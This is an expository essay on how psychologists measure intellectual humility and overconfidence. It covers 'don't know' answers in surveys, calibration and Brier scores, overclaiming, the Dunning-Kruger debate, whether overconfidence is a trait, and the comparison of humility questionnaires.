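*Experimenting with a 'Third Way' in Political Knowledge Estimation* (Miller and Orr, 2008) compared three versions of a web survey, which encouraged "don't know" answers, discouraged them or left the option out. Estimates of knowledge were highest without the option, but blind guessing alone would produce that result. The paper's stronger argument is that when everyone has to answer, bold people no longer gain more points from lucky guesses than cautious people do. But the least informed people then gain the most. On ten questions with four options each, someone who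 knows eight answers can expect 8.5 points and someone who knows none can expect 2.5, so a real difference of eight points shrinks to six.

Jessee (2015), in *"Don't Know" Responses, Personality, and the Measurement of Political Knowledge*, used a statistical model instead of an experiment and also concluded that these responses conceal little knowledge. People who said "don't know" appeared to know even less than people who answered wrongly. Shen and colleagues report that he also found that the tendency to say "don't know" did not vary with personality. But personality questionnaires measure broad traits, and a narrower habit, such as hating to be caught out, might still matter.

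A few people probably choose "don't know" even when they know the answer. According to *Supporting Information for Guessing and Forgetting*, some research suggests that about 3% of people who know a fact do this on a closed question.

How much knowledge a "don't know" answer hides also depends on who is answering. Brown and Pope (2021), in *Mechanical Turk and the "Don't Know" Option*, repeated Luskin and Bullock's experiment on three online platforms. Two reproduced the original result, but on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay, respondents did hide knowledge behind "don't know". Brown and Pope attribute this to the workers' experience of attention checks and other quality controls, which teach them to avoid errors. If that is right, these workers were as cautious as people taking an exam, even though the survey didn't penalise mistakes.

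This may also explain why exam and survey results seem to contradict each other. When an exam penalizes wrong answers, students withhold some that have a fair chance of being right. Ordinary surveys have no such penalty, so people who have some idea of the answer can give it, and most of those who still say "don't know" do not know the answer.

Mondak therefore seems to have been largely wrong about hidden knowledge in ordinary surveys. His complaint about guessing can still hold, because it doesn't depend on hidden knowledge. If neither Nadia nor Tom knows who the foreign secretary is, and only Nadia guesses, she will sometimes get a point. A fair comparison requires making everyone guess, correcting for luck, or asking people how sure they are. YouGov's *The impact of question format on knowledge about politics and government* reports that a format in which people state their certainty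 treated men's and women's knowledge similarly and made people less likely to look up the answers.

Guesses are not always random. Shen and colleagues asked Americans about politically charged facts, such as whether Barack Obama was born in the United States. In a version typical of commercial polls, with no "don't know" option, people were 35 percentage points more likely to choose the right answer when it suited their party. The gap was 21 or 22 points in versions that offered "don't know" and discouraged guessing. Those versions changed several things at once, so the smaller gap can't be attributed to that option alone. Still, many people who had seemed to hold partisan beliefs were apparently guessing in their party's favour.

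### Opinions on laws that do not exist

Surveys also ask for opinions, which have no right answer. Here "don't know" might mean that a person has no opinion or that she can't be bothered to work one out. A 2002 study by Jon Krosnick and colleagues, based on interviews from around 1990, favoured the second explanation. Offering a "don't know" option reduced the number of opinions people gave without improving their quality, and many survey organisations stopped offering it.

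Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, tested this again by asking 4,810 Americans online whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Half the participants could choose "don't know". People with less political knowledge chose it more often, and people who gave an opinion when they could have chosen "don't know" were surer of their opinion than people without that option. This is consistent with people using "don't know" to say that they were unsure, though laziness may also explain some of the pattern. On most issues, the option changed the estimated balance of opinion by only one to three percentage points.

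One participant answered "don't know" to a question about the estate tax, then found the same question a few pages later without that option. The participant wrote to complain and asked the researchers to treat the second answer as "forced and therefore invalid".

George Bishop and colleagues showed in 1980 that some survey respondents will give an opinion on a law that doesn't exist. They asked residents of the Cincinnati area whether they agreed that the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which was fictitious, should be repealed. About a third gave an opinion, but far fewer did so when the interviewer first asked whether they had one. The Washington Post repeated the question nationally in 1995, and 43% took a side.

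The third of Cincinnati respondents who gave an opinion on the invented Public Affairs Act did not necessarily lack humility, because people who are asked about a law reasonably assume that it exists. Someone who distrusts government might agree to repeal anything with that name, and would be giving a sincere opinion about government without claiming to have read or heard of the act. The large effect of asking first whether people have an opinion also suggests that many of them were responding to the form of the question. An opinion on an invented law is therefore weaker evidence of pretence than a claim to be familiar with it.

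### When counting these answers measures humility

A count of "don't know" answers is a poor measure of humility because it falls as knowledge rises. In Winkler's data, students' readiness to answer correlated at .64 with their political knowledge. Using the count as a humility score would therefore tend to rank the best-informed students as the least humble.

When mistakes are heavily penalized, the number of "don't know" answers mostly measures caution. Koriat and Goldsmith's students answered more selectively when the penalty for a mistake was larger, and there is no reason to think the larger penalty made them humbler.

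"Don't know" rates work better as a measure of questions than of people. In *"We Don't Know" Means "They're Not Sure"*, Graham (2021) analysed 161 questions from 11 surveys and found that the share of people who said "don't know" explained about half of the variation between questions in how confident the other respondents were, on average, in their answers. A high rate is therefore a fair sign that the public is unsure about a topic, but this finding doesn't show that people who often say "don't know" are better than others at recognising their own ignorance.

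To learn about humility from "don't know" answers, a researcher has to know whether the person lacked the knowledge. It helps to ask for a best guess afterwards, or to ask about invented things, which nobody can know about. Real items are also needed, to show whether the person says "don't know" to everything. Suppose a survey asks people whether they are familiar with ten real laws and ten invented ones. One man says "don't know" to all twenty. A woman says it to the ten invented laws and to three real ones she has never come across. The man says it more often, but he may just want to finish the survey, while the woman's answers match what she knows. The overclaiming technique also compares the two kinds of item, scoring claims to know invented things against claims to know real ones.

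Whether people admit ignorance also depends on the setting. They risk very little by admitting it to a stranger who will never call again, and the woman who nodded along about the unfamiliar book might have done so without hesitation. To find out whether she would admit it to people whose opinion she cared about, a researcher would have to ask her in front of them.

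## Measuring whether confidence matches knowledge

Researchers measure self-knowledge by comparing how well people think they did on a test with how well they actually did. *Overconfidence* describes a task in which people solve pattern puzzles and rate their confidence in each solution from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten. Other researchers ask people to estimate their total score or their rank among everyone who took the test. The same person can look overconfident on one of these measures and modest on another.

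### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three errors that researchers had often treated as one. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one really did, as when a student expects 15 right answers out of 20 and gets 12. Overplacement is exaggerating how well one compares with other people, as when a driver who is better than only 40% of drivers believes he is better than 90% of them. Overprecision is being too sure that one's belief is right. In Moore and Healy's example, people are at least 90% sure that they scored below 5 on a ten-question quiz, but 20% of them scored above 5. People can therefore be overprecise even when they think they did badly.

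Overestimation and overplacement often move in opposite directions. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others. On easy tasks, people tend to underestimate their scores but think they did better than others. Moore and Healy explain this by saying that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even less about everyone else's. Suppose everyone expects to get about 5 out of 10 on a quiz, but it is very hard and everyone gets 2. A woman who noticed how badly it was going might guess that she got 3. She didn't see the others struggle, so she guesses that they got 4. Her limited information has led her to overestimate her score and underplace herself, without any vanity or modesty.

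### Calibration and sensitivity

People are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often they are right. For example, when they are 70% sure of their answers, about 70% of those answers are right. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Suppose Grace and Leo each answer 20 questions and get 12 right. Grace says she is 60% sure of every answer. Leo says he is 90% sure of ten answers, and nine of them are right. He says he is 30% sure of the other ten, and three of them are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only Leo can tell which answers to withhold. If a right answer earns a point and a wrong one loses a point, he can raise his score from 4 to 8 by giving only the ten answers he is 90% sure of.

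Max gets the same questions right as Leo and divides the questions into the same high- and low-confidence groups, but he says 100% where Leo says 90%, and 60% where Leo says 30%. He is as sensitive as Leo but overconfident. His average confidence is 80%, while only 60% of his answers are right.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts, combines calibration and sensitivity in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability that each answer is right and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Each of Grace's 12 right answers contributes (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 and each of her 8 wrong ones contributes 0.6² = 0.36, so her score is 0.24.

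| | Confidence | Right answers | Calibrated | Sensitivity | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace | 60% on all twenty | 12 of 20 | Yes | 50% | 0.24 |
| Leo | 90% on ten, 30% on ten | 9 of 10, 3 of 10 | Yes | 81% | 0.15 |
| Max | 100% on ten, 60% on ten | 9 of 10, 3 of 10 | No | 81% | 0.20 |

The sensitivity column shows how often a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one, across all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, with ties counting as half. Someone whose confidence is unrelated to whether they are right gets 50%.

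Max has a better Brier score than Grace even though she is calibrated and he isn't. To see why, one can split the score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration error − resolution.

Uncertainty is the share of right answers times the share of wrong ones, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three people. Calibration error is the average squared gap between stated confidence and the share actually right at that level of confidence. It is 0 for Grace and Leo and 0.05 for Max. Resolution measures how well people sort their answers into groups with different success rates. It is 0 for Grace and 0.09 for Leo and Max. Max's sorting therefore lowers his Brier score more than his exaggeration raises it. A researcher who reports only Brier scores would miss that Max's problem is exaggerated confidence, while Grace's is a failure to sort her answers.

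Like confidence-weighted marking, the Brier score gives people a reason to report their confidence honestly. Someone who thinks an answer is 70% likely to be right can expect a penalty of 0.21 if they say 70% and 0.30 if they say 100%.

Superforecasters, the best performers in a large tournament for predicting world events, do very well on these measures. The Behavioural Insights Team (2024) reports that Barbara Mellers and colleagues found their calibration essentially perfect over two years, and says they could distinguish a 62% chance from a 67% one. Making such fine distinctions takes more than calibration, since Grace is perfectly calibrated and makes none. Superforecasters tended to be open-minded and have high crystallised intelligence, but short training modules have also shown promise for improving other people's calibration.

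Sensitivity is harder to compare between people because it depends partly on how good they are at the task. An expert birdwatcher finds many identifications obvious and can easily tell these from her guesses, while a beginner has fewer obvious cases. To account for this, Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau proposed a measure called meta-d′ in 2012. It builds on d′ ("d-prime"), the signal detection measure of how well someone tells two things apart. Researchers calculate the d′ a person would need to produce the same confidence ratings if their confidence used all the evidence behind their choices. If a man has a d′ of 2 but a meta-d′ of 1, his confidence is about as informative as that of someone with half his d′ who uses all the evidence. Dividing meta-d′ by d′ allows a fairer comparison between the beginner and the expert, provided that the model's assumptions about the evidence roughly hold.

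Whichever formula is used, how well people's confidence matches their knowledge depends partly on the questions they are asked. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* compares general-knowledge questions with problems that suggest a wrong answer. In the best known of these problems, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first two experiments, people were as confident in their wrong answers to such problems as in their right answers to general-knowledge questions. Those who solved the problems were even more confident, so people had some sense of whether they were right, but their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well than it did for general knowledge. Two further experiments traced this difference to the tempting wrong answer, and Koriat and Goldsmith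 found much the same with their deceptive questions.

### Claiming to know things that don't exist

Unlike confidence ratings, which require questions with right answers, the overclaiming technique requires only a list of things people might have heard of. Delroy Paulhus and colleagues published it in 2003. People rated how familiar they were with 150 items from ten fields, and a fifth of the items were made up. The scientific terms, for example, included both "plate tectonics", which is real, and "plates of parallax", which isn't.

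Suppose Vera claims to know 60% of the real items and 10% of the invented ones, while Hugo claims 80% and 50%. Hugo recognises more real items, so he would come out ahead if the list contained nothing else. To separate knowledge from a readiness to claim it, researchers can use the formula

*d*′ = *z*(share of real items claimed) − *z*(share of invented items claimed),

where *z* turns a share into a position on a standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. Vera's accuracy is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. Hugo's is 0.84 − 0, or about 0.8. A measure of bias comes from averaging the two *z* values and reversing the sign, so that a positive figure means caution. Vera scores about 0.5 and Hugo about −0.4.

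This method also handles the man who said "don't know" to ten real laws and ten invented ones. He claims the same share of both, so his accuracy is zero and his bias is extremely cautious. The woman who recognised seven of the real laws and none of the invented ones has an accuracy of about 2.2. (The formula breaks down at exactly 0%, so this figure comes from the usual repair of adding half an item to each count and one to each total.)

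Paulhus and colleagues found that accuracy correlated with scores on intelligence tests, while bias correlated with narcissism. The technique is attractive because people have little idea how to fake a good result. If they claim to know everything to seem learned, their accuracy falls. But people can claim to know an invented term without lying or boasting. Someone who half remembers "plate tectonics" from school may honestly find "plates of parallax" familiar.

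Feeling like an expert seems to increase overclaiming. In 2015 Stav Atir, Emily Rosenzweig and David Dunning asked people how much they knew about personal finance, and then how well they knew a list of financial terms, some of them invented, such as "annualized credit". People who considered themselves knowledgeable claimed more knowledge of the invented terms, even after the researchers controlled for their actual knowledge. Warning people that some terms were invented didn't remove the relationship.

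Those results are correlations, so Atir and colleagues also ran an experiment. Some people took an easy geography quiz, which made them feel more knowledgeable without teaching them much. They were then more likely to claim familiarity with American places that do not exist. This is good evidence that feeling like an expert can cause false claims, although the easy quiz may also have led people to expect every place on the next list to be well known.

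### The Dunning-Kruger effect

In 1999 Justin Kruger and David Dunning tested people on logic, grammar and humour, split them into quarters by score, and compared each quarter's results with its estimates. On average, the bottom quarter did better than 12% of people but thought they had done better than 62%. The researchers argued that poor performers lack the skill they would need to notice their mistakes. The top quarter underrated themselves, and Kruger and Dunning thought this was mainly because they overrated everyone else.

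Kruger and Dunning found that people in the bottom quarter rated themselves lower than those in the top quarter did, but the difference in self-ratings was much smaller than the difference in performance. They did not find that the least competent people are the most confident, as the popular version of their result claims.

Critics reply that much of the pattern would appear even if poor performers judged themselves as well as everyone else does. One reason is luck. Suppose that a group of students would each average 12 out of 20 on a test, and that each predicts a score of 12. Some have bad luck with the questions and get 8, while others have good luck and get 16. The low scorers seem to have overestimated themselves by four points and the high scorers to have underestimated themselves by four, though nobody has misjudged their ability. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

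Research on children had the same problem. In earlier work, very overconfident children kept up their performance on a memory task better than others did, which suggested that overconfidence helped them learn. *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?* replicated this pattern with 30 children aged six to eight, but attributed it to regression to the mean and how researchers had selected the groups. A child who has an unlucky first round looks overconfident and will probably do better in the next one.

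Errors in people's self-ratings have a similar effect. In Fortune (2023), the mathematician Eric Gaze describes inventing 1,154 people and giving each a random test score and a random self-rating. The bottom quarter of any group outperforms 12.5% of people on average, but random ratings average 50%. *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (PsyPost) reports that the invented low scorers therefore overrated themselves by 37.5 percentage points. Random ratings represent people with no insight into their performance, so the simulation is evidence that Kruger and Dunning's graph can't be used to tell whether only the incompetent lack insight or everybody does, but it isn't evidence that real people judge themselves well.

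If self-ratings were random, the top quarter would underrate themselves by as much as the bottom quarter overrate themselves, but in the 1999 data the errors at the bottom were much larger. A general tendency to think oneself above average can explain the difference. If everyone claimed to beat 66% of people, the bottom quarter would rate themselves 53.5 points too high on average and the top quarter only 21.5 points too low. The limits of the scale also matter, because a student who scores zero cannot underestimate their score and one with full marks cannot overestimate it. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022) include these limits in their model in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*.

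These objections are old. *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (2021), a post on a statistics blog, lists versions from 2002, 2008 and 2020, and raises the question of why they have had so little effect. In the 2020 paper, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski also proposed a better test. If people of low ability are especially bad at judging themselves, their self-ratings should be more scattered than other people's, and should rise less with ability. They looked for both patterns in people's estimates of their own intelligence and found little sign of either.

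Dunning (2022) answers in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents* that several studies avoid the artefact. Jan Feld and colleagues asked economics students to predict their exam results but sorted them by their grades in earlier courses, so that bad luck in the exam could not put a student in the bottom group. The effect shrank somewhat but remained. It also remained when researchers adjusted for the unreliability of the tests. These methods address luck in the scores, but not the possibility that everyone is equally bad at rating themselves.

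Rachel Jansen and colleagues provide better evidence on that point. They gave a logic quiz and a grammar quiz, each to more than 3,500 people, and compared several models of how people might estimate their scores. In the best-fitting model, poor performers were worse at judging whether each of their answers was right, as Kruger and Dunning originally proposed. This is a difference in sensitivity rather than average overconfidence.

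Dunning's example of a resuscitation class is harder to interpret. Of 95 medical students, 36 failed the test, and only three of those 36 realised it. However, students who failed can misjudge their result only by thinking they passed, so looking only at them guarantees that every error will look like overconfidence. Even after watching a video of themselves, 19 of the 36 still didn't realise they had failed. This result is more informative because they apparently couldn't recognise their mistakes even when they saw them.

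The size of the effect also depends on the subject. Dunning and colleagues asked people what £100 would be worth after 20 years at 5% compound interest. The answer is £265, but people who add £5 a year get £200 and feel sure of it. People with no theory about interest know they are guessing. In this research the effect was strongest where people had a systematic misconception, so a wrong theory may harm self-knowledge more than ignorance does. Elsewhere the effect is hard to find. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* is one example, and PsyPost's *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge* describes students whose estimates of their political knowledge were close to the truth on average. Telling them their results didn't lower their confidence, because it was already low.

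In their 2026 paper *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, Dawson and de Meza reanalysed data from thousands of people with a model that allows for chance in both test scores and predictions. According to the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*, they found that people are generally overconfident and that the ablest are the most so, perhaps because able people gain most from advertising an ability that others can't see. If they are right, the usual claim that the least able are the most overconfident is backwards. Jansen's result could still hold, because people can, like Grace, be bad at judging individual answers without being overconfident on average.

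There is reasonable evidence that poor performers are worse at spotting their own mistakes, at least in logic and grammar, but the claim that they overrate themselves most is in serious doubt. Dunning still argues that their overconfidence matters in practice, whether it comes from a lack of insight or a noisy estimate. In a study of over 1,100 medical students, those who got a D+ or lower on an exam had expected a B− on average, and they will treat patients with that mistaken view of what they know.

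### Is overconfidence a trait?

Overconfidence can survive a great deal of correction. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* surveyed 3,388 tournament chess players, who had competed for nearly 19 years on average. Chess players have a public number, the Elo rating, that summarises their results. On average they thought their true ability was 89 points above it, enough for a player to expect about 63% of the points against someone with his own rating. (A junior who is improving fast may be right about this, since ratings lag behind.)

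People can be overconfident on average even if no one is consistently more overconfident than others. Confidence itself does seem to be a trait. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* reviews many studies in which people who were surer of their answers on one kind of task were also surer on others. But overconfidence is confidence minus accuracy, and accuracy varies with the task and with luck. Someone who expects 6 out of 10 on each of two tests but scores 3 and 8 will look overconfident on the first and underconfident on the second, although their confidence was the same on both.

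The psychologist Don Moore told the Center for Open Science that his recent research with two colleagues did not support the idea that overconfidence is a trait. They had 381 baseball fans predict the winners of games, solve pattern puzzles and guess strangers' weights from photographs. The average correlation between tasks was only .12 for overestimation and .10 for overplacement, but .68 for overprecision. However, the researchers measured overprecision by comparing how widely each person spread their guesses about everyone else's scores with the actual spread, which was the same for every participant. The high correlation may therefore partly reflect people's habits in using the answer scale.

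Jabin Binnendyk and Gordon Pennycook argued in *Individual differences in overconfidence* that ordinary tasks obscure how overconfident a person tends to be, because the results also depend on skill. They showed people images so blurred that people's estimates of their scores were unrelated to their actual scores, so anyone who claimed a high score had no basis for it. Across studies of 1,293 people, this measure predicted a broad range of behaviour better than overestimation on two ordinary tests did.

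The two camps then ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which opponents agree on the tests and register their predictions before seeing any data. Pennycook's view was that people who expected to do well on one task without good reason should expect to do well on others too, while Moore's earlier results suggested that little would carry over. *Is Overconfidence a Trait?* reports the results for 942 American adults, who did several new tasks in which success was apparently random. Confidence on one task was robustly related to confidence on the others, and the two teams concluded that overconfidence "might be a trait".

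The result favours Pennycook's side, but the caution is sensible. When success is random, nobody has grounds for expecting to do better than anyone else, so differences in confidence are differences in overconfidence. This neatly avoids the need to subtract accuracy, but it also makes the result resemble the older finding that confidence is a trait. Someone who always feels lucky might still judge her knowledge of history very well. People who simply prefer high numbers would also produce some of the same correlations.

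Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, found a "core overconfidence" that is common to overestimation, overplacement and overprecision and is stable over time. They accept that individual measures tend to correlate only modestly. Modest correlations are compatible with a trait if researchers combine enough tasks, because luck on one tends to cancel luck on another. If ten tasks correlated with one another at just .12, their total would still have a reliability of about .58. Moore's low correlations and a general tendency toward overconfidence can therefore both be real. If they are, researchers can learn little about how overconfident a person is from one quiz, but a fair amount from a long series.

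Core overconfidence was related to narcissism and to actively open-minded thinking, the habit of looking for evidence against one's own view and weighing it fairly. Lawson and colleagues found that such relationships generally came from either confidence or accuracy, not both. For example, the more open-minded baseball fans in Moore's study overestimated themselves slightly less on the pattern puzzles because they solved more of them, not because they gave lower estimates.

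## Questionnaires for intellectual humility

Psychologists who measure humility with a questionnaire have to turn a definition into statements that people can agree or disagree with. In *The Development and Validation of the Comprehensive Intellectual Humility Scale*, Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse (2016) defined intellectual humility as "a non-threatening awareness of one's intellectual fallibility". Few people could rate themselves on that phrase, so the researchers looked for everyday wording. They gave a definition to two small focus groups, one from a university and one from the general public. They asked participants to explain it in their own words and to describe someone with a lot of this quality and someone with little.

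The discussions and earlier writing on humility produced 187 candidate statements. Comments from 18 experts, pilot studies and statistical tests reduced these to 22. Half are reversed, such as "My ideas are usually better than other people's ideas", so agreeing with them lowers the score.

Alfano and colleagues included a wider range of statements. They wrote 52 and kept any that fitted at least one philosopher's or psychologist's definition, even if another definition ruled it out. They avoided wording that would require people to say anything like "I am humble", because it sounds odd.

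### Sorting the statements

Researchers then use factor analysis to look for a few underlying qualities, called factors, that would explain why people who agree with one statement tend to agree with certain others. Each statement has a loading, which in the simplest case is its correlation with the factor. If a single factor is all that two statements have in common, the correlation between them should be the product of their loadings:

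*r*₁₂ = *λ*₁ × *λ*₂.

In Alfano and colleagues' final version, "I like to be the smartest person in the room" has a loading of −.77 on intellectual modesty, and a statement about taking pleasure in knowing more than others has a loading of −.66. Multiplying the two loadings shows that the statements should correlate at about .51. For statements that belong to different factors, the product of the loadings is also multiplied by the correlation between the factors. With loadings of .77 and .70 and a factor correlation of .40, the expected correlation is only .22. A group of statements that correlate strongly with one another and weakly with the rest therefore shows up as a separate factor.

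Alfano and colleagues first ran an exploratory analysis, which lets the data suggest the groups, on the answers of 442 students. A strict statistical rule pointed to seven factors, but they chose eight because these were easier to interpret. They judged four of the eight to be central to humility:

- open-mindedness, which includes being willing to learn from anyone
- intellectual modesty, or caring little about one's intellectual reputation
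- corrigibility, or taking correction calmly
- engagement, or interest in ideas one doesn't understand or share.

They dropped the other four groups, which were curiosity, feeling special for knowing things, manipulating people to get information, and taking credit for other people's ideas. All three statements in the group about feeling special contained the words "feel special", so they may have correlated only because they meant nearly the same thing.

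The four central factors correlated more with one another than with the rest, which supports the choice. But factor analysis only shows which statements correlate, and the researchers decided which groups of statements counted as humility. They also chose the factors' names, and they admit that reasonable people might call their open-mindedness factor "modesty".

A confirmatory analysis checks whether the same grouping of statements fits the answers of new people. On one common measure of fit, 1 is a perfect match and .90 is a lenient minimum. Alfano and colleagues' four-factor model reached .90 among the people whose answers they had used to trim the scale, but .84 among 1,185 new people. Some drop was to be expected because the researchers had picked the statements that worked best in the first group. Two other measures of fit were acceptable.

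They also found that most people score high on the open-mindedness statements. Hardly anyone agrees with "Only wimps admit that they've made mistakes", so the statement can identify very arrogant people but is little use for telling ordinary people from unusually humble ones.

### Checking the finished scale

There are several kinds of evidence for construct validity. A scale has convergent validity if it correlates with other measures of the same quality, and discriminant validity if it isn't just measuring something else. It has incremental validity if it predicts something better than existing measures do.

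Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse expected their scale to correlate with other measures of humility, but to have little or no correlation with low self-regard, conformity or the wish to look good. They also expected it to predict open-mindedness better than general humility scales do. Their results supported the scale, but the open-mindedness test was rather easy to pass because five of the scale's 22 statements are about being open to changing one's mind.

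They regarded humility as a lasting disposition that varies somewhat with the situation, so they predicted that people's scores on two occasions would correlate at about .70 or more. The correlation was .75 after one month and .70 after three.

### Comparing the scales

The General Intellectual Humility Scale, which Mark Leary and colleagues published in 2017, is the shortest of the well-known questionnaires. It is designed to measure only how much people recognise that their beliefs may be wrong because the evidence, or their ability to judge it, is limited. Rick Hoyle and colleagues' Specific Intellectual Humility Scale measures the same recognition for a single topic, which the researcher writes into the items.

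Knöchelmann, Kemmer and Cohrs (2026), in *Intellectual Humility: Validation and Comparison of Four Self-Report Scales in the German Context*, gave German versions of four scales to 698 people who matched Germany's population in age, gender and education. The reliabilities below are from that group.

| Scale | What it treats as humility | Statements | Factors | Example | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
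| General | Recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong | 6 | 1 | "I accept that my beliefs and attitudes may be wrong" | .77 |
| Comprehensive | Awareness of one's fallibility without feeling threatened | 22 | 4 | "I am willing to hear others out, even if I disagree with them" | .87 |
| Alfano and colleagues' | Several qualities drawn from competing definitions | 23 (22 in the final English version) | 4 | "I like to be the smartest person in the room" (reversed) | .81 |
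| Specific | Recognising that one's view on a particular topic may be wrong | 9 | 1 | "I recognize that my views about gun control are based on limited evidence" | .92 |

The Comprehensive scale has a higher alpha than the General scale only because it is longer. For *k* statements with an average correlation of *r̄*, alpha is roughly

*α* = *k r̄* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r̄*).

Solving for *r̄* gives an average correlation between statements of about .36 for the General scale, .23 for the Comprehensive scale and .16 for Alfano and colleagues' scale. The Specific scale's average is unsurprisingly higher, at about .56, because its statements all concern the same opinion.

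The Limitations-Owning scale is named after a definition of humility proposed by four philosophers, who also helped create the scale. In *Finding Middle Ground Between Intellectual Arrogance and Intellectual Servility*, Haggard, Rowatt and colleagues (2018) treat humility as a mean between those two failings. They found three factors: owning one's limitations, appropriate discomfort with them, and love of learning. Scores were very stable over five months. The German study did not include this scale.

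People who scored high were less dogmatic and also more assertive. The assertiveness result is useful because a scale that measured servility instead of humility would probably have shown the opposite. Love of learning is a less obvious component. In the original account, caring about knowledge is what turns the trait of humility into a virtue, so a total score that includes it doesn't separate the trait from the virtue. The greedy manager who cultivates humility to get promoted should score lower on this part, though he could simply say that he loves learning.

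### Do they measure one thing?

If the scales all measured the same quality, people who scored high on one should score high on the others. Knöchelmann and colleagues found these correlations, with estimates of what they would be without measurement error in brackets:

| | General | Comprehensive | Alfano and colleagues' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | .47 (.71) | | |
| Alfano and colleagues' | .37 (.48) | .68 (.87) | |
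| Specific | .31 (.36) | .25 (.35) | .15 (.19) |

The two long scales would rank people similarly, but the General scale correlates less strongly with them. Alfano and colleagues' scale correlated less strongly with the General scale (.37) than with a general personality trait of honesty and modesty (.48), measured with statements about things like refusing bribes.

Knöchelmann and colleagues conclude that the General, Comprehensive and Specific scales measure the same underlying quality. That seems generous to the Specific scale, whose correlations were low. Low correlations needn't be a fault, though, because someone can be humble about most things and stubborn about rent caps. Participants also had to choose a policy on which they had a clear opinion, so the Specific scale probably measured their humility where it was lowest.

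The four parts of the Comprehensive scale aren't very closely related either. In the German data, a model with one overall factor fitted worse than a model without it. When a model does include an overall factor, that factor mostly reflects respect for other people's viewpoints, which loaded .99 on it in the original American data and .85 in the German data. Lack of overconfidence, which sounds more central to humility, loaded .26 and .42.

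The General scale has the same problem. Knöchelmann and colleagues found that it correlated at .50 with respect for others and .52 with openness to revising one's views, but at only .16 with lack of overconfidence, which Leary and colleagues considered the most central part of the Comprehensive scale. So people's willingness to accept that their beliefs may be wrong was only weakly related to whether they thought their own ideas were better than everyone else's.

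The wording may be part of the explanation. People who tend to agree with whatever they read will score high on the General scale and on the openness and respect parts of the Comprehensive scale, none of which have reversed statements. They will score low on the other two parts of the Comprehensive scale, where every statement is reversed. This habit alone would produce some of the pattern, and the models fit better when Knöchelmann and colleagues made small allowances for things like reversed or similar wording.

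Translation can also change what a statement measures. "I feel no shame learning from someone who knows more than me" loaded .67 on open-mindedness when Alfano and colleagues tested it in English, but .07 in their Swiss-German version. The reverse-scored statement "A disagreement is like a war" caused particular trouble in Germany, and Knöchelmann and colleagues suggest that the country's role in the Second World War made it irritating to answer.

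*Consolidating the measurement of intellectual humility* analyses ten scales of humility and related qualities in ten studies with 5,922 people, and combines them into the Collected Intergroup Intellectual Humility scale. Its five parts are open-mindedness, a sense of intellectual superiority, defensiveness, arrogance, and a tendency to criticise one's own group. The last part is there because, as Beautiful Minds' *What's the Best Measure of Intellectual Humility?* explains, it is much easier to criticise an opposing group than one's peers. This tendency turned out to be distinct from the tendency to criticise oneself, so people who readily admit their own mistakes may never admit those of their party.

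Five parts are hard to explain if all the scales measure one thing, but a factor analysis can only group the statements that researchers have written. If earlier researchers wrote many statements about arrogance, arrogance will probably appear as a factor. Criticism of one's own group could appear because the researchers deliberately included statements about groups. None of the five parts is named after knowing the limits of one's knowledge, although most definitions begin there.

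Three of the five parts are failings, and some researchers measure only failings. Leary (2018), in *The Psychology of Intellectual Humility*, traces this older approach to research after the Second World War on the authoritarian personality, which includes the conviction that one's own beliefs are absolutely correct. More recently, Marco Meyer, Mark Alfano and Boudewijn de Bruin developed the Epistemic Vice Scale, which measures indifference to the truth and rigidity in the face of evidence. People may find it easier to recognise a failing in themselves than to claim a virtue, but a low score doesn't establish that someone is humble. A servile student who cares about the truth and changes her mind whenever anyone objects would also score low.

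### What belongs in the definition

Leary thinks that intellectual humility is fundamentally cognitive and should be distinguished from the features that tend to accompany it. On this view, recognising that one may be wrong can lead to respect for other people's opinions and calmness under criticism, but these aren't part of humility.

One reason for a narrow definition is that a broad score is hard to interpret. Suppose Ana and Ben both score 82 out of 110 on the Comprehensive scale:

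| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for others' viewpoints (out of 30) | 30 | 24 |
| Openness to revising one's viewpoint (out of 25) | 20 | 20 |
| Lack of overconfidence (out of 30) | 12 | 28 |
| Not feeling threatened by disagreement (out of 25) | 20 | 10 |

Ana listens politely to everyone but thinks she is nearly always right. Ben doubts his own opinions but takes disagreement as a personal attack. A researcher who used only their total questionnaire scores would treat them as equally humble.

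The other reason is that a scale that already counts good treatment of opponents as humility can't show whether humility leads to it.

Krumrei-Mancuso and Rouse's definition is narrower than their scale. They write that awareness of one's fallibility "should result in" openness, respect and the rest, which makes these effects of humility. A thermometer also measures temperature by its effect on mercury, and this works because the mercury rises for only one reason. But someone may respect other people's opinions out of humility, because their parents were strict about manners, or because they don't much care who is right.

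The objection to a narrow definition is that it leaves out what people do about their limitations and why. For example, the pundit who bluffs about current affairs could honestly agree that his beliefs may be wrong, and so get a high score.

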